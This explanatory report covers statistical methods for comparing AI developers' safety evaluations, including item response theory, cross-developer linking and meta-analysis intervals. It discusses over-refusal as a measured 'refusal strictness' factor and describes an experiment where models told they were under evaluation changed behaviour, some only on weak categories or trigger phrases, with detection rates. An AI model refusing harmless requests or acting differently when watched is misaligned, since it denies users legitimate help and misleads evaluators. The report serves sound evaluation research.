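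ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what the four firms evaluating OpenAI will study. Several researchers think the firms have less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a story on Boise State Public Radio's site that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can report how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding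 is unfavourable.

These arrangements mostly investigate one company's models, training or safety claims, so they won't automatically produce comparable failure rates. METR is the only evaluator in the table at both companies, but it has broader access at Anthropic. If it found more problems there, the reason could be worse safety or the broader access. To tell which, METR would have to run the same tests with the same access at both companies. An evaluator could start with public models without working inside either company, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran the 2025 exercise through their ordinary APIs. Apollo, for example, could test current models from both companies on the 13 scheming scenarios and on new scenarios that weren't developed by attacking either company's models.

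## Item-level analysis of safety benchmarks across 192 models

A published total doesn't show which items a model passed. If two models each refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests, they may have failed on the same 20 requests or on 20 different ones. With the individual answers, an analyst can make paired comparisons, recalculate scores when a developer left out some items, and find items that are unusually hard for one company's models. Developers rarely publish individual answers, but researchers can collect them by running public benchmarks themselves.

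### How item response theory works

Item response theory is a group of statistical models developed for scoring exams. In AI safety, the language models are the test-takers and the prompts are the items. The most common version gives the probability that a model responds safely to an item as

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's latent level, which is a position on an abstract scale, not a percentage. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as the level increases:

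| Item | Model at level −1 | Model at level 0 | Model at level +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty (a = 1, b = 0) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Medium difficulty, sharp (a = 3, b = 0) | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Easy (a = 1, b = −3) | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The information an item gives about a model is a²P(1 − P). For a model at level 0, the sharp item gives 9 times as much information as the medium one and about 50 times as much as the easy one. A few well-chosen items can therefore replace many that almost every model passes.

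### Eight benchmarks and three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) applied this method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team collected one response from each available model to each prompt and scored it with the benchmark's prescribed judge. They then removed items without valid scores and items on which all the models did equally well or badly, which left 5,067 items.

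The team estimated a separate level for each model on each benchmark, then looked for patterns across the 134 models with complete scores. Three factors explained 77% of the variation in these levels, compared with 47% for a single factor:

| Factor | Benchmark | What counts as a pass | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing a harmful request | Language model |
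| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity model |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | Text matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | Text matching |

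Models' levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so reporting both adds little information beyond reporting one. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging all three benchmarks therefore partly cancels out the differences between models. If one developer reports HarmBench and another reports an average that includes OR-Bench-Hard, the two "safety scores" measure different things.

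The finding that there is more than one factor is more certain than the exact number, because some of the team's criteria favoured two factors and others three. By contrast, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that safety was mainly one-dimensional. The results don't necessarily conflict, because that study used only jailbreak prompts and a single judge. A set of benchmarks that also covers truthfulness and needless refusals can have more dimensions.

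### Shorter tests and audits of single models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the item estimates to shorten the tests. In an adaptive test, a program chooses each item based on the model's previous answers. About ten adaptive items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and reproduced the models' rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 50 items, however, random selection estimated scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

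*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that adaptive testing reduced the number of items about a hundredfold on benchmarks whose items varied widely in discrimination, and by less on benchmarks with more uniform items.

Short tests are better suited to tracking a model during training than to close comparisons between developers. Adjacent models in a ranking can easily change places even when the overall correlation is 0.94. The best of the team's fixed 25-item tests had a typical error of 0.041. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is about 4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 4% one.

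Individual answers can also reveal unusual behavior. A model that fails easy items but passes much harder ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. To test this check, the team told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models applied the instruction to every item, and others only to their weakest category of harm or to prompts with a trigger phrase.

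With a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of runs that changed only the weakest category and 97% of runs with a trigger. It caught only 35% of runs that changed every item, because a model that becomes more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model at a higher level. Comparing the model's level with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. Each detection rate comes from about 30 runs, so the 90% has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 98%. The models were following simple instructions, and a model trained to evade detection would probably be harder to catch.

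A third check compares a model's new answers with its stored ones. Two months after the first collection, one model's TruthfulQA results had changed on 33.6% of items, far more than the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. This check would be useful for a reference model that evaluators can't download.

The 192 models don't include the newest flagships, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and the prompts don't test models as agents. The team's blog post, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, warns that the item estimates apply to this group of models and that future models will need new estimates. An item that separated models well in 2025 may no longer do so once every new model passes it.

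Estimating item properties also takes many models. If an item perfectly separates a small group of models, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Even with 192 models, the analysis needed a statistical penalty on extreme values. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half of the models kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half without the penalty, compared with 68% with it. An analyst with two or three models from each of three developers would have to use item estimates from a larger study.

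### When an item favours one developer's models

*Measurement invariance* means that a test works the same way for different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a standard definition from psychology:

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ),

where F is the distribution of the scores X, and g is the group. If the groups are developers, two models at the same latent level should have the same chance of passing each item, whichever company built them. An item that breaks this rule shows *differential item functioning*.

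Suppose developers A and B each have 20 models, all equally safe, and give them the same ten items:

| Item | A's models that pass | B's models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each of items 1 to 9 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Item 10 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All ten items | 72% | 67% |

The 5-point gap in the totals comes entirely from item 10. An exact test for that item gives a p-value of about 0.002, below the 0.005 threshold corrected for testing ten items. With 400 items, the corrected threshold would be 0.000125, and the same difference would not be significant.

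Small groups make the problem worse. With three models from each developer, an item that all of A's models pass and all of B's fail has a two-sided p-value of 0.1, the smallest possible. With 400 items, each developer would need at least nine models for even that split to meet the corrected threshold.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran this kind of analysis on 398 HarmBench items with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They grouped the models into three bands by overall level and compared the companies within each band. Thirteen items differed between the companies by more than chance would explain. Changing all thirteen from all failures to all passes for one company would raise its average by only 3.3 points.

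HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on each type separately, only one item remained flagged. This suggests that much of the apparent difference came from combining several abilities in one score. Reproducing a song, for example, depends partly on whether the model memorised it. But the separate scores came from the same items as the comparisons, so matching on them could also have hidden real differences between the companies.

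A flagged item isn't necessarily unfair. Item 10 might contain a phrase that B's models misread, or it might reveal a real weakness in B's training that the other items don't. People have to read the prompt and the responses to tell which is true. The method also can't detect a bias that affects every item equally. If a judge is slightly harsher on B's models on every item, their estimated level falls, but no item stands out.

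Small gaps in a ranking can depend on which items the test contains. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studied five capability benchmarks, keeping only the half of the items that differed least between model families. The overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the benchmarks, 31–47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within 1 point of each other changed order. Keeping a random half of the items typically reversed only 11–25% of these pairs.

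### Linking two developers' tests

Publishing every answer doesn't by itself make two developers' tests comparable. Item response theory uses only the difference between a model's level and an item's difficulty, θ − b. If developers A and B each test only their own models on their own items, an analyst can add the same number to all of B's levels and difficulties without changing any predicted answer. The analyst therefore can't tell whether B's models are safer or its items are easier. The same ambiguity between model and method affects published totals.

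*Linking* removes it by using something the two tests share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the two usual options, which are common items and common test-takers. Suppose both developers also test the same reference model and estimate these levels:

| | Developer A's test | Developer B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Shared reference model | 0.4 | −0.5 |

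The reference model's level is 0.9 lower on B's test than on A's, so the analyst adds 0.9 to B's results. This raises B's own model from 0.9 to 1.8, above A's model at 1.2.

One shared model is enough only if both tests use the same unit. Otherwise the conversion is

level on A's scale = s × level on B's scale + c,

which has two unknowns and needs at least two shared models. More are needed to check the result. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined six systems that had taken both the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of the link was 0.98 on a log-odds scale but 1.31 in plain percentages. The paper estimates that detecting a 10% departure from the expected link would take about 23 to 31 shared systems.

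Developers' current system cards offer far fewer models for comparison. OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-injection results both include GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol can be used to convert other models' scores between the two versions of the test. If the difference between versions is constant in log-odds, Astra's attack success rate on OpenAI's version converts to about 5.9% on Anthropic's. Assuming a constant ratio instead gives a similar figure, 6.3%.

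Two developers could link their safety results without running each other's models if both used a common set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues linked safety results in ten languages this way, using 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages. The shared prompts would have to work equally well for both developers' models. If 10 of 40 prompts were one unit easier for one developer's models for reasons unrelated to safety, a simple average over the prompts would shift the link by 0.25 units. Both developers would also have to keep the prompts out of training.

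Researchers can also link whole benchmarks through the models tested on them, without using individual answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this because item-level data are unavailable for many benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that, under this approach, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight even though the answers would be unchanged.

### Many models from few developers

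The 192 models in the AI Security Institute study came from 36 developers, but seven of them supplied 122 models. Alibaba alone supplied 36 and Anthropic six. Because models from one company aren't independent, the effective number of models in a simple average is smaller than 192. A standard formula is

n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between models from the same developer and m is the average group size, weighted towards large groups. In this study m is about 14.7. If ρ were 0.3, the 192 models would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. If it were 0.5, they would provide as much as 24.

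Even this may be optimistic, because some models from different companies are related. The names of several models from Nous Research, Nvidia and DeepSeek show that they build on Meta's Llama. An analyst who grouped models only by company would treat these models as unrelated to Meta's.

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) shows how much a few models can affect a claim about a developer. The study compared 18 models from six organisations on traits such as flattery and overconfidence. Meta had the worst average rank, largely because of one small model. Without that model, Meta moved from fifth to third of the five ranked organisations on two traits. Bosnjakovic calls the pooled p-values optimistic because the hundreds of answers per organisation came from only three or four models.

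A clustered analysis treats the developer as the unit. One way is to resample whole companies instead of individual models. Leaving out one company at a time, as Wang and colleagues did in their benchmark audit, is a simpler check. Another is a mixed model, which estimates several sources of variation together:

log-odds of a safe response = average + developer effect + model effect + item effect.

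The US standards institute NIST recommends mixed models for AI evaluation in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report applies them to 22 AI models on three capability benchmarks to estimate each question's difficulty and to separate variation between questions from variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question. Adding a developer effect would extend the approach to clustering of models by developer.

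NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. If a model always responds safely to 900 of 1,000 prompts and always fails on the other 100, its rate on that benchmark is exactly 90%, with no chance error. The 90% has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points as an estimate for similar prompts in general. Developers that write their own prompts need to include this error when they compare results.

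The same choice arises for developers. More models and items make a comparison of OpenAI's current models with Anthropic's more precise. But for a claim about developers in general, such as that companies with a certain policy build safer models, the sample size is the number of developers, so three developers with 40 models each still give k = 3.

### Could the latent scale be an artefact?

Item response theory will estimate a latent level from any consistent pattern of answers, even one unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reports such a pattern in the answers of 56 language models to personality and risk-preference tests. The pattern was response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale regardless of the question. On the personality test, it explained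 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

Meyer and colleagues separated bias from personality by using statements with opposite meanings. On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might give 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A model that gives 4 to both appears inclined to agree rather than anxious or calm. Average answers to the two kinds of statement rose and fell together across the models, but moved in opposite directions across people. More capable models showed less bias but still had some. On a test with only one kind of statement, agreement with everything would look like a strong and reliable trait.

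Many safety benchmarks have this weakness because they contain only harmful requests. A model can score well by recognising harm or by refusing almost anything. OR-Bench-Hard provides the opposite kind of item, since a model passes by answering. If both scores are put on the same standard scale, half their sum reflects how well a model does on both kinds of request, and half their difference reflects its readiness to refuse. The readiness part then accounts for a share of the variation equal to

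(1 − r) / 2,

where r is the correlation between the scores. The correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 with SORRY-Bench and HarmBench put this share at about 84–89%. Most of the difference between models on these tests therefore seems to come from how readily they refuse, not from how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The similarity to the 81–90% for personality tests is partly a coincidence, and the two results have different implications. A researcher learns almost nothing about a model's personality if it agrees with every statement, whereas a model that refuses every request does avoid helping with a weapon, even if it is also useless. Refusal strictness is therefore a real behaviour, but developers shouldn't present it as good judgement about harm. Readers can tell the two apart if a developer also reports how its model handles harmless requests. Meyer and colleagues' result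 applies more directly to safety tests with fixed answer options, where a model may favour one label, such as "unsafe", regardless of the content.

Differences between judges could also create artificial factors. In the AI Security Institute study, each of the three factors corresponds to a different kind of judge. Language models scored the four refusal-strictness benchmarks, other trained models scored the two truthfulness benchmarks, and text matching scored the two contextual-harm benchmarks. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both consist of harmful requests, yet neither falls under refusal strictness with the other harmful-request benchmarks. This grouping may be due to the content of the prompts or to the judges. Rescoring the stored AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer responses with the judge used for HarmBench would show whether they still belong to separate factors.

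## What medicine does with two to five trials

Medical researchers regularly work with as few sources as a comparison of AI developers would have. When several trials test the same treatment, reviewers often combine the results in a *meta-analysis*, an average that gives more weight to precise trials. *Characteristics of meta-analyses and their component studies in the Cochrane Database* (Davey, Turner and colleagues, 2011) counted the trials in 22,453 meta-analyses by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The median was three trials, with 36% of the meta-analyses combining only two and about three-quarters combining five or fewer. Those counts date from 2008, but *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* found a similar median of four in 2,512 Cochrane reviews available in 2018.

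Reviewers with only two to five trials may use a heterogeneity test to choose how to average the results, use a wider interval, add outside evidence about how much trials usually differ, or decline to average. Drug regulators also use equivalence tests, in which a company must show that two products are practically the same.

Few of these methods are established for AI safety figures. OpenAI gives confidence intervals for its jailbreak results, and researchers have run equivalence tests on AI models' accuracy and on translation scores. Applying the wider intervals, outside evidence or equivalence margins to safety rates is a proposal by analogy with medicine. The safety examples in this section are illustrations, not published analyses.

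The average of OpenAI's failure rate for Astra and Anthropic's for Opus 5 would describe neither model. But if several institutes each tested both models, it would make sense to average the differences they found between the models.

### Letting a heterogeneity test choose the method

Reviewers can average trials in two ways. A *common-effect* analysis assumes that every trial estimates the same quantity and that results differ only by chance. A *random-effects* analysis assumes that the trials' true results vary, with standard deviation τ, and usually gives a wider interval. Under "test-then-pool", a reviewer runs Cochran's Q test and uses the common-effect average if the result is not significant.

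Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, say that reviewers should never choose between the two analyses this way. The main problem is that Q often misses real heterogeneity when there are few sources. The table shows what happens with three sources that have equal standard errors (SE):

| True τ | Chance that Q is not significant | Chance that the common-effect 95% interval then contains the true average |
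|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Equal to SE | 78% | 83% |
| Twice SE | 45% | 62% |

When standard errors are equal and results are normally distributed, Q is statistically independent of the average, so a non-significant Q doesn't make the common-effect interval more reliable. If τ is twice the standard error, test-then-pool gives a falsely precise interval almost half the time, and more than a third of those intervals miss the true average.

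### The Hartung-Knapp interval

The ordinary random-effects interval has a similar fault. It treats the estimate of τ as if it were exact, so it is often too narrow when there are few trials. The Hartung-Knapp method corrects for this by using the observed scatter of the results and a larger multiplier. The reviewer first gives each result a weight and calculates the weighted average:

wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

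ȳ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The 95% interval is then

q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (k − 1)

ȳ ± t × √(q / Σ wᵢ),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The ordinary interval uses 1.96 in place of t and leaves out q.

If the standard errors are equal, the interval simplifies to ȳ ± t × s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the k results:

| Sources | t | Distance from the average to each end |
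|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 × s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 × s |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.6 × s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 × s |
| 9 | 2.31 | 0.8 × s |

If three evaluators report failure rates of 2%, 3% and 4% for one model, the standard deviation s is 1 percentage point and the interval runs from 0.5% to 5.5%. For a given s, adding a third source narrows the interval far more than adding any later one, because the interval extends 9.0 times s on either side of the mean with two sources and 2.5 times s with three.

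With two sources, the interval is often too wide to use. *Climatotherapy in marine and dead sea environments for musculoskeletal and rheumatologic conditions* pooled two studies of pain, one in osteoarthritis and one in fibromyalgia. The average effect was −0.47 standard deviations, with an interval from −5.47 to 4.53. An effect of 5 standard deviations in either direction is implausible, so the interval includes every effect a doctor would have thought plausible beforehand.

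For two equally weighted results, the interval extends 6.35 times the gap between them on either side of the average. The calculation doesn't use the number of patients or prompts, so two results that happen to be close produce a very narrow interval. The data-leakage tests by Korea and Singapore give examples of both very narrow and very wide intervals. The next table shows the average of the two institutes' differences between models, in percentage points, with equal weights and assuming the runs are independent. Model A was the safest of the three models and Model C the least safe.

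| Difference in safety rate | Singapore | Korea | Ordinary interval | Hartung-Knapp interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A minus Model B | 21.4 | 21.0 | 13 to 30 | 19 to 24 |
| Model A minus Model C | 42.5 | 31.6 | 26 to 48 | −32 to 106 |

Both institutes found that A's lead over C was larger than its lead over B. Taken literally, though, the Hartung-Knapp intervals would show a precise lead over B and leave open whether A is safer than C. The interval for A over B is also misleadingly narrow. Each institute's difference between A and B has a standard error of about 6 points, so the two results are close by luck.

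A common modification replaces q with 1 whenever q is below 1. This prevents the narrow intervals, but for A minus B it gives −34 to 76. In *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many combinations of trial sizes, numbers of trials and heterogeneity. The original interval worked well when the trials were equally precise, but it missed the true average too often when they were not. They recommend the modified version for trials of unequal precision, although it is very conservative when there are few trials. They consider neither version satisfactory for two trials.

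The choice of interval can change a conclusion. Röver and colleagues reanalysed three studies of a genetic variant and childhood arthritis. The ordinary interval and the original Hartung-Knapp interval both excluded "no association", but the modified Hartung-Knapp interval included it. In *White matter hyperintensity burden and post-stroke cognitive impairment*, all the intervals for the pooled result of four studies excluded an odds ratio of 1, but the original Hartung-Knapp interval (2.19 to 3.76) was narrower than the ordinary one (2.10 to 3.92). The modified interval, which the paper used as its main check, was wider than both (1.73 to 4.75).

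Methodologists disagree about how much to rely on the Hartung-Knapp method. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, recommend it as the primary method, especially with few studies. For two or three studies, Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to show both the ordinary and Hartung-Knapp intervals, because the ordinary one is probably too narrow and the Hartung-Knapp one may be too wide. In one of their examples, three trials all favour a treatment, but the Hartung-Knapp interval includes large harm. They warn that relying on this interval could lead reviewers to dismiss a treatment that works.

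Cochrane's software prompts reviewers to use Hartung-Knapp when there are more than two studies and the estimate of τ is above zero. This rule avoids the worst intervals but brings back some of the problem with test-then-pool. For three equally precise sources whose true τ equals their standard error, a standard estimate of τ is zero 39% of the time, and the reviewer would then use the ordinary interval, which is too narrow.

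Showing both intervals is better for AI figures. If they support the same decision, the choice of method doesn't matter. If they don't, readers should know that the decision depends on an assumption about τ that can't be tested with two or three sources.

### Three studies of AI literacy

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, September 2026) shows how much these choices can matter, although it concerns people's knowledge of AI rather than the safety of AI models. This meta-analysis pools three correlations between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on a test of it.

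| People in the study | Correlation | Weight if τ is zero | Part of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | .21 | 4% | 2.92 |
| 514 | .04 | 19% | 0.12 |
| 2,131 | .05 | 77% | 0.05 |

Verí transformed each correlation r into ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a variance of 1/(N − 3) for N people. Q is 3.09 (p = 0.21), and I² is 35%. Almost all of Q comes from the smallest study.

Two respected methods then give different estimates of the heterogeneity. Restricted maximum likelihood chooses the τ² that best fits the data, which is zero. The Paule-Mandel method chooses the τ² that makes q equal to 1, which is 0.0033, or a τ of about 0.06. The next table shows the results for both. The ordinary interval in the second row is recalculated from the three studies, and Verí reports the others.

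| Estimate of τ² | Average correlation | Ordinary 95% interval | Hartung-Knapp 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .055 | .018 to .092 | −.047 to .156 |
| 0.0033 | .072 | −.01 to .16 | −.113 to .252 |

A reviewer who tested for heterogeneity first would see a non-significant Q, use the common-effect average and report a small positive correlation, with an interval from .018 to .092. The other three intervals include zero. Raising the estimate of τ² from zero to 0.0033 also cuts the largest study's weight from 77% to 49% and moves the average towards the small study with the high correlation.

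These differences matter to someone who wants to know whether the correlation is above zero. They matter much less to an employer who wants to replace a test with a questionnaire, because every interval in the table stays below .3, which is far too low to justify the swap. The choice of method may matter just as little in a safety comparison if the decision depends only on whether a difference is very large.

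Removing one study leaves two (k = 2), and the Hartung-Knapp interval is again erratic. It runs from −.747 to .828 without the largest study, but from −.002 to .098 without the smallest, because the two remaining correlations are then only .01 apart.

The data also have problems that no interval can fix. The largest study reports a p-value of .11 for its correlation, but a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should give a p-value of about .02. Verí kept the full sample size and disclosed the discrepancy. If the correlation came from fewer people, that study has too much weight.

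All three studies also come from one research programme and use the same family of questionnaires. Verí therefore tried combining them into a single result and adding a study by another team. That left two results, with an average of .084 and an interval from −.430 to .557. A reader of AI safety figures faces the same problem when one company supplies several of the results.

### Using earlier evidence about τ

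Reviewers who have too few trials to estimate τ can start from what is already known about it. In a Bayesian analysis, they describe the plausible values with a probability distribution, called a *prior*, and then update it with the data:

updated probability of τ ∝ prior probability of τ × likelihood of the data given τ.

For k sources with equal standard errors, and no prior opinion about their average, the likelihood of the data given τ is proportional to

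(SE² + τ²)^(−(k − 1)/2) × exp( −(k − 1)s² / [2(SE² + τ²)] ).

The analysis averages over the possible values of τ, weighted by their updated probabilities, so the final interval accounts for the uncertainty about τ. Röver and colleagues suggest that using Bayesian methods and outside evidence may improve very small meta-analyses.

The prior matters a lot when there are few sources. Suppose the three evaluators' figures of 2%, 3% and 4% each have a standard error of 0.54 points. The table uses a common prior, the right half of a bell curve centered at zero. With a scale of 1 point, this prior gives τ a 68% chance of being below 1 point and a 95% chance of being below 2.

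| Scale of the prior | Updated median of τ | Updated 95% upper limit of τ | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 2.1% to 3.9% |
| 1 point | 0.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.7% to 4.3% |
| 3 points | 1.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.7% to 5.3% |

The interval for the average is more than twice as wide with the last prior as with the first, although the data are identical. The ordinary interval is 1.9% to 4.1%, and the Hartung-Knapp interval is 0.5% to 5.5%. The ordinary interval doesn't use a prior, but it still makes an assumption, because it treats τ as if it had been measured exactly.

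Medicine can take priors from a large archive of past meta-analyses. Davey and colleagues sorted 22,453 of them by medical field, treatment and outcome so that researchers could study how much heterogeneity is typical of each kind. A reviewer with three trials of a drug can then base a prior for heterogeneity on many similar comparisons.

AI researchers could reasonably disagree about where to find such a record. Joint tests by government institutes are one candidate, because several evaluators tested the same model, but the estimates of τ from these tests vary widely. The estimate was 0.6 points for the corrected arithmetic scores, 2.9 before the correction and about 5 for the reading test. For Models A and B in the data-leakage tests, the institutes' figures imply a τ of about 15 points. A prior based on the data-leakage tests would therefore be about 25 times as wide as one based on the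 corrected arithmetic scores.

Databases of published benchmark results offer many more comparisons, but *Evaluation Cards* found that few model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and those few may not be typical. Developers also revise their tests often, so a prior from 2025 may not describe the methods used in 2026.

An analyst would also have to convert τ to the log-odds scale, because a τ of 15 points makes no sense for failure rates near 3%. Model A's results imply a τ of about 0.6 on that scale, so one standard deviation either side of a 3% failure rate would run from about 1.7% to 5.3%.

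Even a value this rough helps in judging two published figures, such as the failure rates of 3% and 6% that developers A and B reported for their own models in an earlier example. The gap between them is statistically significant and equals 0.72 in log-odds. If method effects have a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. Differences in method alone would therefore often produce a gap this large.

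A single model tested by two institutes can't establish a prior of 0.6, and Models B and C would give larger values. But an analyst can use the calculation to judge whether the gap between the two published figures is large compared with typical method effects, which no test on those figures alone can show. Joint tests that report results for the same model are therefore valuable even to readers who never see that model in a system card. Until there are more of them, an analyst should choose several priors before looking at the figures and publish the results for each.

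### Declining to pool

Deeks and colleagues point out that a review doesn't have to contain a meta-analysis, and that an average can mislead when results vary greatly or point in opposite directions. For two groups of trials on depressive symptoms, *Effects of physical activity-centered programs on mental health in adolescents* still reported the pooled result, but only as a description, and based its interpretation on the individual studies and a written synthesis.

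Differences in how trials were run are a stronger reason not to pool their results than differences in their patients. If a treatment works better in some hospitals than in others, the average effect can still be useful. But Deeks and colleagues note that when trials measure the effect with different biases, a random-effects average is correct only if the biases balance out, which they consider unlikely.

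The effects of AI developers' measurement methods have the same problem. If most developers' judges miss some harmful responses, most reported failure rates are too low, and so is their average. A large τ widens the interval around that average but doesn't correct the bias.

*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* objects that the heterogeneity remains when reviewers decline to pool, and that a written summary of very different studies can be more subjective than a calculation. Without a formula, a reviewer can give the most space to results that support the conclusion they favour. Brini and Leung also think researchers give up on pooling too easily. They say the decision should depend on the research goal and whether the average would be meaningful, not on whether the results are statistically similar.

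For AI safety figures, that rule usually favours reporting the results separately. A customer choosing between two developers wants to know how their models differ, which an industry average doesn't show. A table listing each figure with its standard error, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the judge is more useful. To limit subjectivity, the reviewer can decide in advance which figures to include and what size of difference would matter. Pooling is reasonable when several evaluators have measured the same difference between the same models, as Korea and Singapore did.

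### Making sameness the claim to prove

An ordinary significance test assumes that two things are the same and checks for evidence that they differ. Small studies rarely find such evidence, so under this test a company would have a better chance of showing that its generic drug matched the original if it ran a poor trial. Regulators therefore require the company to demonstrate that the two drugs are similar. The company usually measures how much of each drug reaches the blood, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts must lie entirely within 80% to 125%.

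The same logic applies to a difference Δ between two rates, with an equivalence margin m. The starting assumption is that the difference is at least as large as the margin:

|Δ| ≥ m.

The analyst runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to reject Δ ≤ −m and one to reject Δ ≥ m. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval for Δ lies between −m and m. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.)

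Suppose two models fail on 2% and 3% of 1,000 prompts each. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.70, so the 90% interval runs from about −0.15 to 2.15 points. The test was too small to show a significant difference, because the 95% interval also includes zero. It was also too small to show equivalence within a margin of 1 point, because the 90% interval extends beyond that margin.

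Equivalence tests need many prompts. If both true rates are p, the number per model for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m².

For true rates of 2.5%, this gives:

| Equivalence margin | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,040 |
| 1 point | 4,200 |
| 0.5 points | 16,700 |

These numbers are for models whose true rates are exactly equal. If the rates differ by half a point, showing equivalence within 1 point takes about 12,000 prompts per model.

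AI researchers have begun to use these tests outside safety. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality. It justified the margin by comparing it with the usual spread of scores and with disagreement between human raters, and also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight models in 28 pairs. It used a margin of 5 points because the gap between these models and the next group was 30 to 48 points. That justification is weaker, because a difference can be small compared with another difference and still matter to users.

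In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 eligible claims that compressed models, which need less memory, perform as well as the originals. None stated a margin in advance or came with the individual answers needed to check it. The claims concern accuracy, but a developer that calls two safety results "similar" without a margin makes the same mistake.

Singh also shows how similar totals can hide different behaviour. Two compressed versions of one model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 points on 1,000 arithmetic problems, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between the versions and 8.5% went from wrong to right.

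When both models answer the same prompts, the required number depends on how often their results disagree. The formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²,

where d is the share of prompts that only one model fails. If two models each fail on 2.5% of prompts and disagree on 3%, a margin of 1 point requires about 2,600 prompts instead of 4,200. Developers that use their own private prompts can't make this saving. (Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.282. Because both one-sided tests have to succeed, the resulting numbers give about 60% power for identical models, not the stated 80%.)

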